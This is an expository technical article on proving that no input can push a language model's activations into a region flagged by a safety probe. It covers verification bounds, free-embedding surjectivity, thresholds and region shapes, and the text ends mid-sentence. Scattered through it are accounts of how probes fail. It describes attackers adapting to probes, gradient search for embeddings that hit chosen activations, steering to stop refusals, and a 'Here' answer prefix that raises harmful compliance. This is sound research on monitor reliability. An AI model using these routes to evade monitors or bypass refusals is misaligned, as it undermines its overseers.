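# Certifying that no input can drive a model's activations into a flagged concept region

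## Activations, probes and reachable sets

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before it produces a word. The intermediate lists, called activations, carry information about the text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect a chosen concept in them, such as harmful intent in a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes to detect misuse into user-facing versions of its model Gemini.

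A probe classifies a model's activations on one input at a time. A certificate would be a mathematical proof that no input in a whole set can push the activations into the region that the probe flags. The tools for attempting such a proof come from neural network verification, a branch of computer science that developed through work on image classifiers and aircraft controllers, most of them far smaller than today's language models.

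### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that use a list of 201,088 tokens and accept up to 131,072 tokens per input. A lookup table gives each token its embedding, which is a vector of 2,880 numbers in these models. The larger model then passes the vectors, one per token position, through 36 layers.

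Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every position, weighted averages of vectors derived from that position and the ones before it, with weights that themselves depend on the vectors. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, both parts take their input from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. If a and m stand for what the attention and feed-forward parts add, the activation at one position after layer ℓ is

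h⁽ℓ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + (a⁽¹⁾ + m⁽¹⁾) + … + (a⁽ℓ⁾ + m⁽ℓ⁾),

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding. Only attention moves information between positions, and it draws on the current and preceding positions alone, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds into its formal description of the architecture. So the activation at position 50 depends on the first 50 tokens and on nothing after them. Any statement about "the activation" therefore has to name a layer and a position. In some recent models it has to name a little more: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times wider than the vector that each layer takes in, so there is a further choice about which numbers the probe gets.

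Before each attention and feed-forward part, the model rescales a copy of the residual stream, an operation called layer normalisation. The gpt-oss models use a version that divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that rescaling is needed because the residual stream is a sum of more and more vectors, so its length grows from layer to layer. Layer normalisation makes proofs harder because the divisor depends on every entry, so a change in one entry shifts all the others, and the result is difficult to bound.

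### The probe and its threshold

The residual stream has become the standard place to attach a probe, according to *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a system for running probes on live models. The simplest kind is the linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the activation, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b, and it scores an activation h as w·h + b. It flags h when the score reaches a threshold t. The flagged region is then

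R = {h : w·h + b ≥ t},

which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, the boundary included.

Papers differ slightly in how they define the score and threshold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) sets the threshold at zero for its probes of harmfulness and dishonesty. Kramár and colleagues map the score to the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and compare the result with a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid is increasing, this is equivalent to comparing the raw score with ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so τ = 0.8 corresponds to a raw threshold of about 1.39. Their linear probe also averages w·h over all positions in the prompt, so a certificate for it would have to apply to that average. These differences don't change the problem much, because the raw score is still linear in the activations.

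A certificate holds for one particular w. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a linear direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models, but two ways of extracting activations at the same layer gave nearly perpendicular directions, so a proof about one would establish almost nothing about the other.

### The claim to prove

Let X be the set of inputs that the certificate covers, and let h(x) be the activation that input x produces at the chosen layer and position. The claim is

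for every x in X, h(x) is not in R.

For a linear probe, this is the same as

max over x in X of w·h(x) + b < t.

(If X is infinite there may be no single highest-scoring input. A bound strictly below t on all the scores still proves the claim.)

This is a special case of the standard problem in the field, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) describe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* as showing that if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. Here Y is everything outside R. Their "output" is the network's final output, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the existing methods that scale to larger networks certify only outputs. This limitation is easy to work around for a linear probe. Cutting the network off after the chosen layer and attaching w·h + b as the last layer makes the probe score the final output.

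The same claim has a geometric form. The reachable set is the set of all activations that inputs in X can produce,

H = {h(x) : x in X},

and the claim is that H and R have no point in common.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) address a different question that is easily confused with this one. They draw boxes around the activations of known harmful prompts and check whether a safety classifier scores every point in a box above its threshold. Their proof covers the classifier's last step. It starts from a region of activation space and does not establish which points in that region an input can reach.

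### Searching from below, bounding from above

The obvious way to attack the claim is to search for an input that breaks it. The best score found so far, L, is a lower bound on the true maximum. If L reaches t, the claim is false, and the input that produced L is a counterexample. If L stays below t, the claim may still be false, because an untried input could reach t. Trying every input is infeasible, since the gpt-oss token list allows about 10⁵³ prompts of just ten tokens. A better search, such as one that follows the network's gradients uphill, will raise L but can't show that no input scores higher.

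A proof requires an upper bound on the score. Suppose a calculation on the network's weights yields a number U that no input in X can score above. If U is below t, then every input in X is safe, including those nobody has run. The true maximum lies between L and U, which leaves three possible results.

| Result | Condition | What one has in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | U < t | A proof covering every input in X |
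| Refuted | L ≥ t | A concrete input in X whose activation is in R |
| Undecided | L < t ≤ U | Neither |

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, since a method that always returns "undecided" is sound. Liu and colleagues call a method complete if it never returns "undecided" and never reports a violation where there is none. A sound and complete method that always finishes therefore gives a correct answer to every question.

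Such methods exist for networks built from linear steps and ReLUs (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). A program can carry a flat-sided input set through the layers and obtain the exact reachable set as a collection of flat-sided pieces. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to use this set to prove or disprove the property. Verification is NP-complete, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes, so the running time of every known exact method can increase very steeply as the network grows. Transformers add a further difficulty because attention and normalisation bend flat-sided sets into curved ones.

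So most methods for larger networks replace the exact set H with an over-approximation Ĥ, a simpler set that contains all of H and possibly more. If Ĥ does not intersect R, then neither does H, and the claim is proved; *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) states this as a lemma. If Ĥ does intersect R, the overlap may consist entirely of points that no input produces. As Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), when an approximate method fails to find a proof, we do not know whether the property holds.

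### A drawing in words

Albarghouthi gives a simple example. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and the reachable set were the diagonal line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the coordinates were always equal. A method that tracks the range of each coordinate separately finds that both lie between 0 and 1. Its over-approximation is therefore the whole unit square, which loses the information that the coordinates are equal.

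A probe whose score is the first coordinate minus the second, with a threshold of 0.5, flags the lower right-hand corner of the square. The score is 0 all along the diagonal, so the true maximum is 0, but the certified upper bound is 1 because the square includes the point (1, 0). The threshold lies between these two values, so the claim is true but the result is "undecided".

An upper bound like this one, which is correct but too loose to decide the question, is called vacuous. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the threshold and the direction of the probe. At t = 1.2, the same bound of 1 would have been enough. For a probe that adds the two coordinates, the bound is exact because the diagonal and the square have the same maximum, 2. Splitting the set into smaller pieces can sometimes settle an undecided case. If we cut the diagonal into three equal pieces and put each in its own small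 square, the difference between the coordinates can never exceed one third. That is below 0.5, so the original claim is certified, though this takes three calculations instead of one.

One can always compute a finite upper bound for a typical transformer. Layer normalisation limits the size of the input to each attention or feed-forward part, which limits how much each part can add to the residual stream, and adding up these limits gives a bound. This bound is unlikely to be below t, so almost all of the difficulty is in finding one tight enough to use.

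### What counts as a refutation

Liu and colleagues warn that reporting a violation whenever Ĥ overlaps R can be wrong, because the true reachable set may still be clear of R. The field's annual contest therefore requires tools that report a violation to supply the input that causes it. Under the 2026 rules (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), a correct proof and a correct counterexample each earn 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, and the organisers run its input through the network themselves.

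Even this is not exact, because computers round their arithmetic. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance in effect changed the problem, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the submitted input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output then fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but its answer no longer counted against another tool's proof. Similarly, if a probe's highest score lies within rounding error of t, the verdict can depend on which software ran the network.

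### Who would want a certificate

*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for language model outputs and describes one likely user, a developer deciding whether a saved version of a model is fit to deploy. An outside auditor would use a verifier similarly, as would a company that builds a product on a downloaded model and has no other assurance about it.

A good probe for harmful requests should flag harmful requests, so if X contains all prompts, the claim that no input in X is flagged is false. The claim is worth proving when X is narrower, such as small rewordings of a harmless prompt, or when no prompt should evoke the concept, such as an intention to deceive the user. Even then, a certificate only rules out inputs being flagged, so it doesn't defend against attackers who want harmful prompts to go unflagged. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not much reduce the success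 of such attackers when they adapt to the probe.

Developers currently rely on testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the model. Kezins and colleagues object that testing can rule out only the attacks that were tried, not all possible attacks. *BEAVER* makes a similar objection to benchmarks and sampling, which examine only a few of a model's responses. Enough testing is probably convincing for many practical purposes, but there is some evidence on how much testing that can require.

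In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained small transformers to recognise whether a binary addition was correct, with 150 models for each of three number lengths. Every model they tested had already passed two rounds of checks without a mistake, each using up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a large held-out test, errors still appeared in 1 of the 150 models for 8-bit numbers, 10 of those for 10-bit numbers and 44 of those for 12-bit numbers. The ten faulty 10-bit models made a median of only 5 errors each, and no two failed on the same input. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten by random sampling, a tester would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test pool.

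They prove that, for any function a given transformer design can compute, a design with one more attention head and six more residual-stream coordinates can also compute a huge number of near-copies, each wrong only on its own small block of inputs. Ruling out all the near-copies by testing individual inputs takes a number of tests that grows exponentially with input length. This is a worst case, and training may rarely produce such models. The theorem concerns input-output behaviour rather than probes, but a probe's flag is also a function of the input, and there is no obvious reason it could not have the same kind of rare exception. The theorem applies to a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, whereas someone computing an upper bound works from the weights and can see an extra attention head.

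## Choosing the set of inputs the certificate covers

Whether a probe flags any input in X depends heavily on what X contains. X could be every sequence of embedding vectors, every prompt, or only the inputs close to one chosen prompt. The choice also determines whom the certificate protects against, because someone who runs the model's weights can give it inputs that an ordinary user can't type. Several examples below use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, a prompt can contain up to 1,024 tokens, and the activations of its smallest version have d = 768 numbers.

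| Input set | How many members | Who can supply them |
|---|---|---|
| All embedding vectors | Infinitely many, of any size | Someone who runs the weights |
| All prompts | Finitely many, about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ for GPT-2 | Any user |
| A ball around one prompt's embeddings | Infinitely many, all close together | Someone who runs the weights |
| Token substitutions or listed paraphrases of one prompt | Finitely many, sometimes few enough to run | Any user |

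### All embedding vectors

Embeddings normally come from the model's lookup table, but anyone who has the weights can skip the table and insert any vectors they like. Engineers do this when they tune a "soft prompt", a set of trained vectors used in place of text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts soft prompts with "hard" ones made of real tokens, a distinction that matters a great deal for certification.

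In a GPT-style model, each attention or feed-forward part computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalisation and f is the attention or feed-forward calculation. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that every function of this form is surjective if f is continuous, meaning that every vector y is the output for at least one input x.

The proof is short. We want an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, which rearranges to

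x = y − f(LN(x)).

Call the right-hand side F(x), so that the task is to find a point that F leaves where it is. The outputs of layer normalisation all lie within a ball of fixed radius, and a continuous f is bounded on such a ball. So there is a number M that the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds, however large x is. Then F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, and in particular F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point. That fixed point is the x we wanted. (Layer normalisation has to be continuous too. The small constant that software adds to the divisor takes care of this.)

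The same argument works for a whole sequence of positions at once, as attention requires, and for root-mean-square layer normalisation, because it uses only continuity and boundedness. It also extends to stacks of layers. To produce a target activation after layer ℓ, we can find an input to the last part that gives the target, treat that input as the target for the part before it, and continue back to the embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab state the result for complete stacks of transformer layers, so it also covers a network cut off at a hidden layer, which is a shorter stack.

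If X contains all embedding sequences, the reachable set H is the entire activation space. Every activation that a probe flags is then reachable, so the claim is false for every probe that flags anything. The proof holds for any weights, so further training can't fix this.

For a linear probe there is an even simpler route, through a bound that Jiang and Haghtalab prove for another purpose. Since each part adds a vector of limited length to the residual stream, the activation h at any position and layer lies within some fixed distance C of the embedding x at that position. The probe's score therefore satisfies

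w·h + b ≥ w·x + b − C‖w‖.

Choosing x to be a large multiple of w makes the right-hand side as large as we like, so the score has no upper limit. We can always compute a finite bound for a transformer if its embeddings are limited in size, but here they aren't. This second argument doesn't need continuity, so it also works for mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks and switch abruptly between them.

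A proof that an input exists doesn't give a way to find it, but on GPT-2 finding one was easy. Jiang and Haghtalab chose 45 target outputs: 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, well after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of random words up to 50 words long. They searched for embeddings that would produce each target, running 200 steps of gradient descent at each position in order. The search succeeded for all 45 and took about ten seconds per token. It may be harder on larger models, but I don't think a developer's safety argument should depend on that.

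Choosing the embeddings freely does not give full control over the activations. Jiang and Haghtalab show that if the model's final activation becomes the embedding at the next position, two successive final activations differ by at most C, so an attacker cannot choose both freely. This bound does not help certify a probe that reads a single position.

Computers also store numbers with limited precision. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) assume that a model can't distinguish embeddings within the same small cube of side ε, and that every embedding has length below some r. They prove that m free d-dimensional embedding vectors can then produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. The reachable set is therefore finite, but it is still very dense. With 2r/ε = 1,000 and d = 768, the limit for a single vector is about 10²³⁰⁴.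 A half-space would normally contain an enormous number of these points.

The limit on embedding length matters more than the precision. If embeddings can be no longer than r, the fixed-point argument shows that inputs can reach every activation of length up to r − C. When r is smaller than C, the argument establishes nothing. C is the sum of worst cases over all the layers, so it probably exceeds the length of ordinary token embeddings. A claim about embeddings of ordinary length could therefore be true.

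### A probe placed after layer normalisation

Some probes read the normalised copy of the residual stream instead of the stream itself. Their scores do have a ceiling, which we can work out exactly. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, rescales the result to length √d, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β. Its output is

LN(x) = γ⊙z + β, with ‖z‖ = √d and the entries of z averaging zero,

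where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The probe's score is then

w·LN(x) + b = (γ⊙w)·z + w·β + b.

Only the first term depends on the input. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the score is at most √d·‖γ⊙w‖ + w·β + b. Because z averages zero, any part of γ⊙w that is the same in every entry contributes nothing. Writing u for γ⊙w and ū for the mean of its entries, the exact ceiling is

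√d·√(‖u‖² − d·ū²) + w·β + b.

The correction is usually tiny. For a probe that reads a single coordinate with γ = 1, it changes √d to √(d − 1), which is the bound that *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives for each coordinate. At d = 768, this lowers the bound from 27.71 to 27.69. The root-mean-square version doesn't subtract the mean, so it needs no correction.

To see how high this ceiling is, suppose w has length 1, γ = 1, the constants are zero, and activations are isotropic (spread equally in all directions). The squared entries of z sum to d, so the typical spread along any one direction is about 1, while the ceiling is 27.7. If scores roughly followed a bell curve, a threshold of 5 would flag about one activation in 3.5 million. Yet a score of 5 only requires z to be at an angle of 80 degrees to w, compared with about 90 for an unrelated vector.

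Real activations are not isotropic. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that a large fraction of the variance lies along a few directions. The average squared value over a full set of perpendicular directions is still 1, so most of those directions must have a spread below 1, which puts the ceiling even further from typical scores. If a probe were aligned with a dominant direction, its typical scores would be closer to the ceiling. With a spread of 10, for example, the ceiling would be less than three spreads from zero.

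Free embeddings attain this ceiling. By surjectivity, some embedding sequence produces any chosen positive multiple of the mean-centred u in the residual stream, and layer normalisation turns that vector into the z that maximises the score. (With the small constant in the divisor, the score only approaches the ceiling as the multiple grows.) The upper bound is therefore tight. For any threshold below it, the verdict is "refuted", and a better verification method can't change that. A threshold above the ceiling makes the claim true, but only because the probe can never flag anything.

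### All prompts

An ordinary user can choose only tokens, whose embeddings come from a fixed table, so the reachable set shrinks to a finite collection of points. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to attacks made through prompts. A flagged region might lie entirely in the gaps between the reachable points.

In activation steering, someone with access to a model's weights adds a fixed vector to its activations to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activation as a steered one.

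Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. An exact match therefore has probability zero when the initial weights are drawn at random, and they extend this result to models trained for a finite number of steps. It covers random steering vectors and vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on two groups of prompts. Someone could pick a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ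 at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. In another test, they put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, adding examples made the model comply more often but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

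None of this certifies that prompts stay out of a flagged region, because the theorem is about hitting a single point. A pin dropped at random on a sheet of graph paper will almost surely miss every crossing, but half the sheet still contains half the crossings. A linear probe flags a half-space, and a prompt is flagged if its activation lands anywhere in it. If a steered activation scores s, above the threshold t, then every activation within (s − t)/‖w‖ of it is flagged too. A useful theorem would have to show that no prompt's activation comes that close or lands anywhere else in the region. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work how close prompts can come to a steered activation, along with the effect of rounding activations to a small set of values.

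Their experiments show that a prompt can produce the same behaviour as steering without matching the steered activation, so ruling out an exact match doesn't rule out a similar effect. Making Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct begin its answer with "Here" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 16% to 96%, close to the 98% that steering achieved. These figures measure behaviour, not probe scores, so they don't establish that a probe would have flagged the prompts.

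The claim that no prompt can drive the activations into the flagged region has to be settled for the particular model and probe, because surjectivity doesn't refute it and the absence of exact matches doesn't prove it.

### How hard the question is for prompts

Theorists study this question as satisfiability, the problem of whether a given transformer accepts any input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) define acceptance as an output of 1, and note that their results would still hold if the output only had to reach a threshold. The threshold version is very close to asking whether a probe ever flags a prompt.

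Sälzer and colleagues proved that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a model accepts any input, is undecidable for a class of transformer encoders, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of tiles can form a triangular arrangement of some size, with given first and last tiles, that obeys rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. No algorithm can solve all such puzzles. Sälzer and colleagues write an arrangement row by row as a string of tokens and build a transformer that uses attention to look up each tile's neighbours and accepts only valid arrangements. An algorithm for satisfiability would then also solve the puzzles. The result still holds when the number of bits in the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

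Deployed models differ from this class in ways that matter. They accept inputs of limited length, and they calculate with a fixed number of bits. Either restriction makes the problem decidable, though still hard:

| Restriction | Result of Sälzer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Input length limited to n, with n written out as n marks | NP-complete |
| Input length limited to n, with n written as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete |
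| Fixed-width arithmetic, repeating position embeddings | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, arbitrary position embeddings | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time for the check. Fixed-width arithmetic helps because it limits how many situations the model can distinguish. If the model accepts an extremely long input, we can cut out a stretch without changing the result, so it must also accept an input of at most exponential length.

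The hardness results assume "hardmax" attention, which gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax, which spreads weight over every position, and Sälzer and colleagues leave that case open. Yu and colleagues have since partly resolved it. They show that, for a softmax decoder, deciding whether some prompt of polynomial length produces a wanted answer is NP-complete, even for one query and with the model always choosing its most likely token. Their formal model omits layer normalisation, and their result concerns outputs rather than probe scores. However, adding a probe seems unlikely to make the problem easier.

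Other variants are no more promising. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention always selects a single position, so it can require exponential memory. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports that the problem is undecidable in general for state space models, an alternative to transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that few works address verifying transformers and that general positive results on decidability have yet to be explored.

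These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, so a particular trained model might be much easier. They also don't rule out a sound but incomplete method that sometimes returns "undecided", as Sälzer and colleagues note.

The usual way to build such a method is to replace the tokens with a continuous set that contains them. For example, each embedding could lie anywhere in the convex hull of the embedding table, which is the smallest convex set containing every token's embedding. A proof for the hull would cover all prompts, but it would also have to cover many vectors that are not token embeddings. If the origin lies inside the hull, the hull includes small vectors pointing in every direction. Layer normalisation scales these up to full size, so the proof has to cover almost any input to the first attention layer, much as it did with free embeddings, although the residual stream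 now starts from a bounded set.

### A neighbourhood of one prompt

Most certificates for neural networks cover far less than all inputs. The standard property is local robustness, which Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define as giving the same classification to an input x and to every input within distance ε of x. For a probe and a prompt with embeddings x₀, the corresponding claim is

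w·h(x) + b < t for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Verifiers can sometimes prove this on real transformers when ε is small enough. Athavale and colleagues point out that the certificate gives no guarantee for any other input, and that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, where the property fails. A prompt that scores just under the threshold may therefore have no certifiable ball of useful size, even if the probe works well.

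A ball's radius can be judged against the distances between real tokens. Distance is often measured as the largest change in any coordinate, with all the tokens' embeddings allowed to move at once. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses balls of this kind with radii of 0.001 to 0.002 on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. It also measures the distance from each of the model's 30,522 tokens to the nearest other token. The smallest of these distances is 0.030 and the median is 0.106, so the radii are 3 to 7% of the change needed for the closest token swap and 1 to 2% of the median.

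A ball of that size contains exactly one prompt, the original. For text, the certificate therefore adds nothing to running the model once and reading the probe, but it also covers small changes made directly to the embeddings, which is the threat the paper addresses. The radius would have to be 50 to 100 times larger to include the nearest substitute for a typical token in embedding space, and that substitute might not be a synonym.

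Token substitutions are a more natural choice if the concern is what users type. X could contain every version of a prompt in which one token changes. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about a million of these, few enough to run them all. Allowing two changes gives about 480 billion. If each of the 20 positions has a list of five permitted tokens, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations. Sets this large have to be bounded instead, typically over a region that encloses the permitted embeddings at each position. The proof still does not cover insertions, deletions or any word missing from the lists. A single typing error can fall outside the set, because it may split one token into several and shift every later token.

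Paraphrases raise a similar problem, because nobody has a formal description of all the ways to reword a sentence. A certificate for "all paraphrases" therefore covers only the set its author defined. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* builds such a set from five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. At each position, it starts from the average of the five embeddings and adds multiples, between −1 and 1, of each paraphrase's difference from the average. This set contains all five paraphrases and every blend of them, and its spread is up to 3,500 times that of the small ball. But running the model five times would be enough to check the five texts themselves. The larger set adds mostly blends that correspond to no text, and it may not contain a sixth paraphrase, particularly one that is longer or shorter.

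Athavale and colleagues avoid choosing a central input. They consider every pair of inputs within distance ε of each other and require the two classifications to agree whenever the network is confident about one of them, which still allows the classification to change near the decision boundary. For a probe, the analogous claim would be that no input scoring well below the threshold has a flagged input nearby. Their method handles feed-forward networks, and they tested it on four. With free embeddings, a transformer would probably fail such a test near the origin, where a tiny change can reverse an embedding's direction and layer normalisation then turns that change into a large one.

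## Turning a concept into a region of activation space

A certificate also needs a flagged region. Researchers find this region from examples, because nobody can write a concept like "harmful intent" as a formula in 768 activation values. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the model's activations on them, and fit a boundary between the two groups. Some choices in this process affect how hard the proof will be.

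### From labelled examples to a score

The labels determine what the region means. A common source is BeaverTails, a collection of about 330,000 annotated sentences in 14 categories of harm. Chen, As and Krause (2025) used it to study their classifiers in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. Labels do not always mean what their names suggest. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) look for a flat boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" plans for vehicles and robots, but they count a plan as safe if a language model correctly judged whether the plan obeys a rule, even when the plan breaks it. Bugs in the data can be worse. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their software once loaded placeholder strings instead of real examples, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting placeholders.

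The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. Given activations hᵢ with labels yᵢ (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), it chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖², where pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b).

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps w from growing to fit noise in the sample. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Many researchers first rescale each coordinate to a common spread. This rescaling is linear and can be absorbed into w and b, so the region is still a half-space.

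The choice of layer affects the proof more than it affects accuracy. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained classifiers at layers from 4 to 28 of several models. Later layers did better on one instruction-tuned model, but accuracy within a model varied by only about three percentage points. A proof about layer 4 has to bound far fewer operations than one about layer 28, so it may be worth losing three points of accuracy to use the earlier layer. An early layer won't work for every concept, because the model may not have computed the concept yet, though it may also have discarded the concept by a late layer. Kramár and colleagues read a layer from the middle of the model.

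The number of claims to prove depends on which token positions a probe reads. Li and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, and Chen and colleagues use the last token of the whole text. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) score tokens as they arrive, so a certificate for this kind of monitor has to bound the score at every position where the monitor could raise an alarm.

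A more flexible probe may fit the concept better. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested probes that multiply two linear scores. On a task about agreement between tokens, these probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points of AUROC (explained below, and given here on a scale of 0 to 100). But the product is high when both scores are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so the flagged region can consist of two separate pieces.

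### Setting the threshold

In this example with invented numbers, a test set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. Benign scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. X is a set of rewordings of one harmless prompt. The highest score anyone has found in X is L = 1.3, and the certified upper bound is U = 2.4.

| Threshold t | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | Verdict on X |
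|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 977 | 23 | 159 | 841 | Refuted |
| 2 | 841 | 159 | 23 | 977 | Undecided |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 999 | Certified |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 turns a refutation into a certificate without changing the model, the probe's direction or the verification method, but it also makes the probe miss half of the harmful prompts. A certificate therefore means little without the miss rate at the same threshold, since even a useless probe that can never flag anything is certifiable on every X.

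Developers have reason to set thresholds high, because most users are harmless and even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of errors on validation data, weighting false alarms most heavily. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets the threshold using whole sessions, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session with 100 checks would have a 63% chance of at least one.

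Papers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented probe has an AUROC of about 0.983 in all three rows of the table.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 on a benchmark for AI agents. At the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 positive cases, though Gao had planned for at least 40 and labels the test as having too few. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7 to 20.0% on the test. A second benchmark had only 23 independent negative examples for calibration. Even if none of them raised an alarm, the true false-alarm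 rate could still be 10%, because a monitor with that rate would raise no alarms on 23 examples about 9% of the time (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09). A certificate proved at a badly calibrated threshold would still be sound, but it would apply to a different region from the one intended.

### The shape of the region

A half-space needs one maximisation, but other shapes need different queries.

| What the monitor flags | Condition for flagging h | What has to be proved |
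|---|---|---|
| A half-space | w·h + b ≥ t | The maximum score is below t |
| Everything outside a safe polytope | φₖ·h > ξₖ for at least one face k | For every face, the maximum of φₖ·h is at most ξₖ |
| The inside of a box | lᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every coordinate i | No reachable activation lies in the box |
| The inside of a ball | ‖h − c‖ ≤ r | The minimum distance to c is above r |

A polytope is a convex set with flat faces. If the safe set is a polytope with K faces, the monitor in effect runs K linear probes and raises an alarm when any of them fires. The overall score is the largest of the K scores, and

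max over x of (max over k of sₖ(x)) = max over k of (max over x of sₖ(x)).

The order of two maximums doesn't matter, so the problem splits into K separate maximisations without loss. The flagged region isn't convex here, but this causes no difficulty.

If the monitor flags the inside of a polytope, a verifier can no longer check each face separately. An activation is safe if it lies outside at least one face, but that face can differ from input to input. Suppose the flagged region is a box and X contains two inputs, one whose activation lies beyond the left face and one whose activation lies beyond the right face. Both are safe, but neither face alone is enough to prove it for both. The verifier has to handle the faces together or split X into parts.

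An over-approximation makes some of these tests easy. Suppose bound propagation shows that each coordinate hᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. This enclosing box misses a flagged box exactly when the two ranges fail to overlap in at least one coordinate. For a ball with centre c, the squared distance to the enclosing box is

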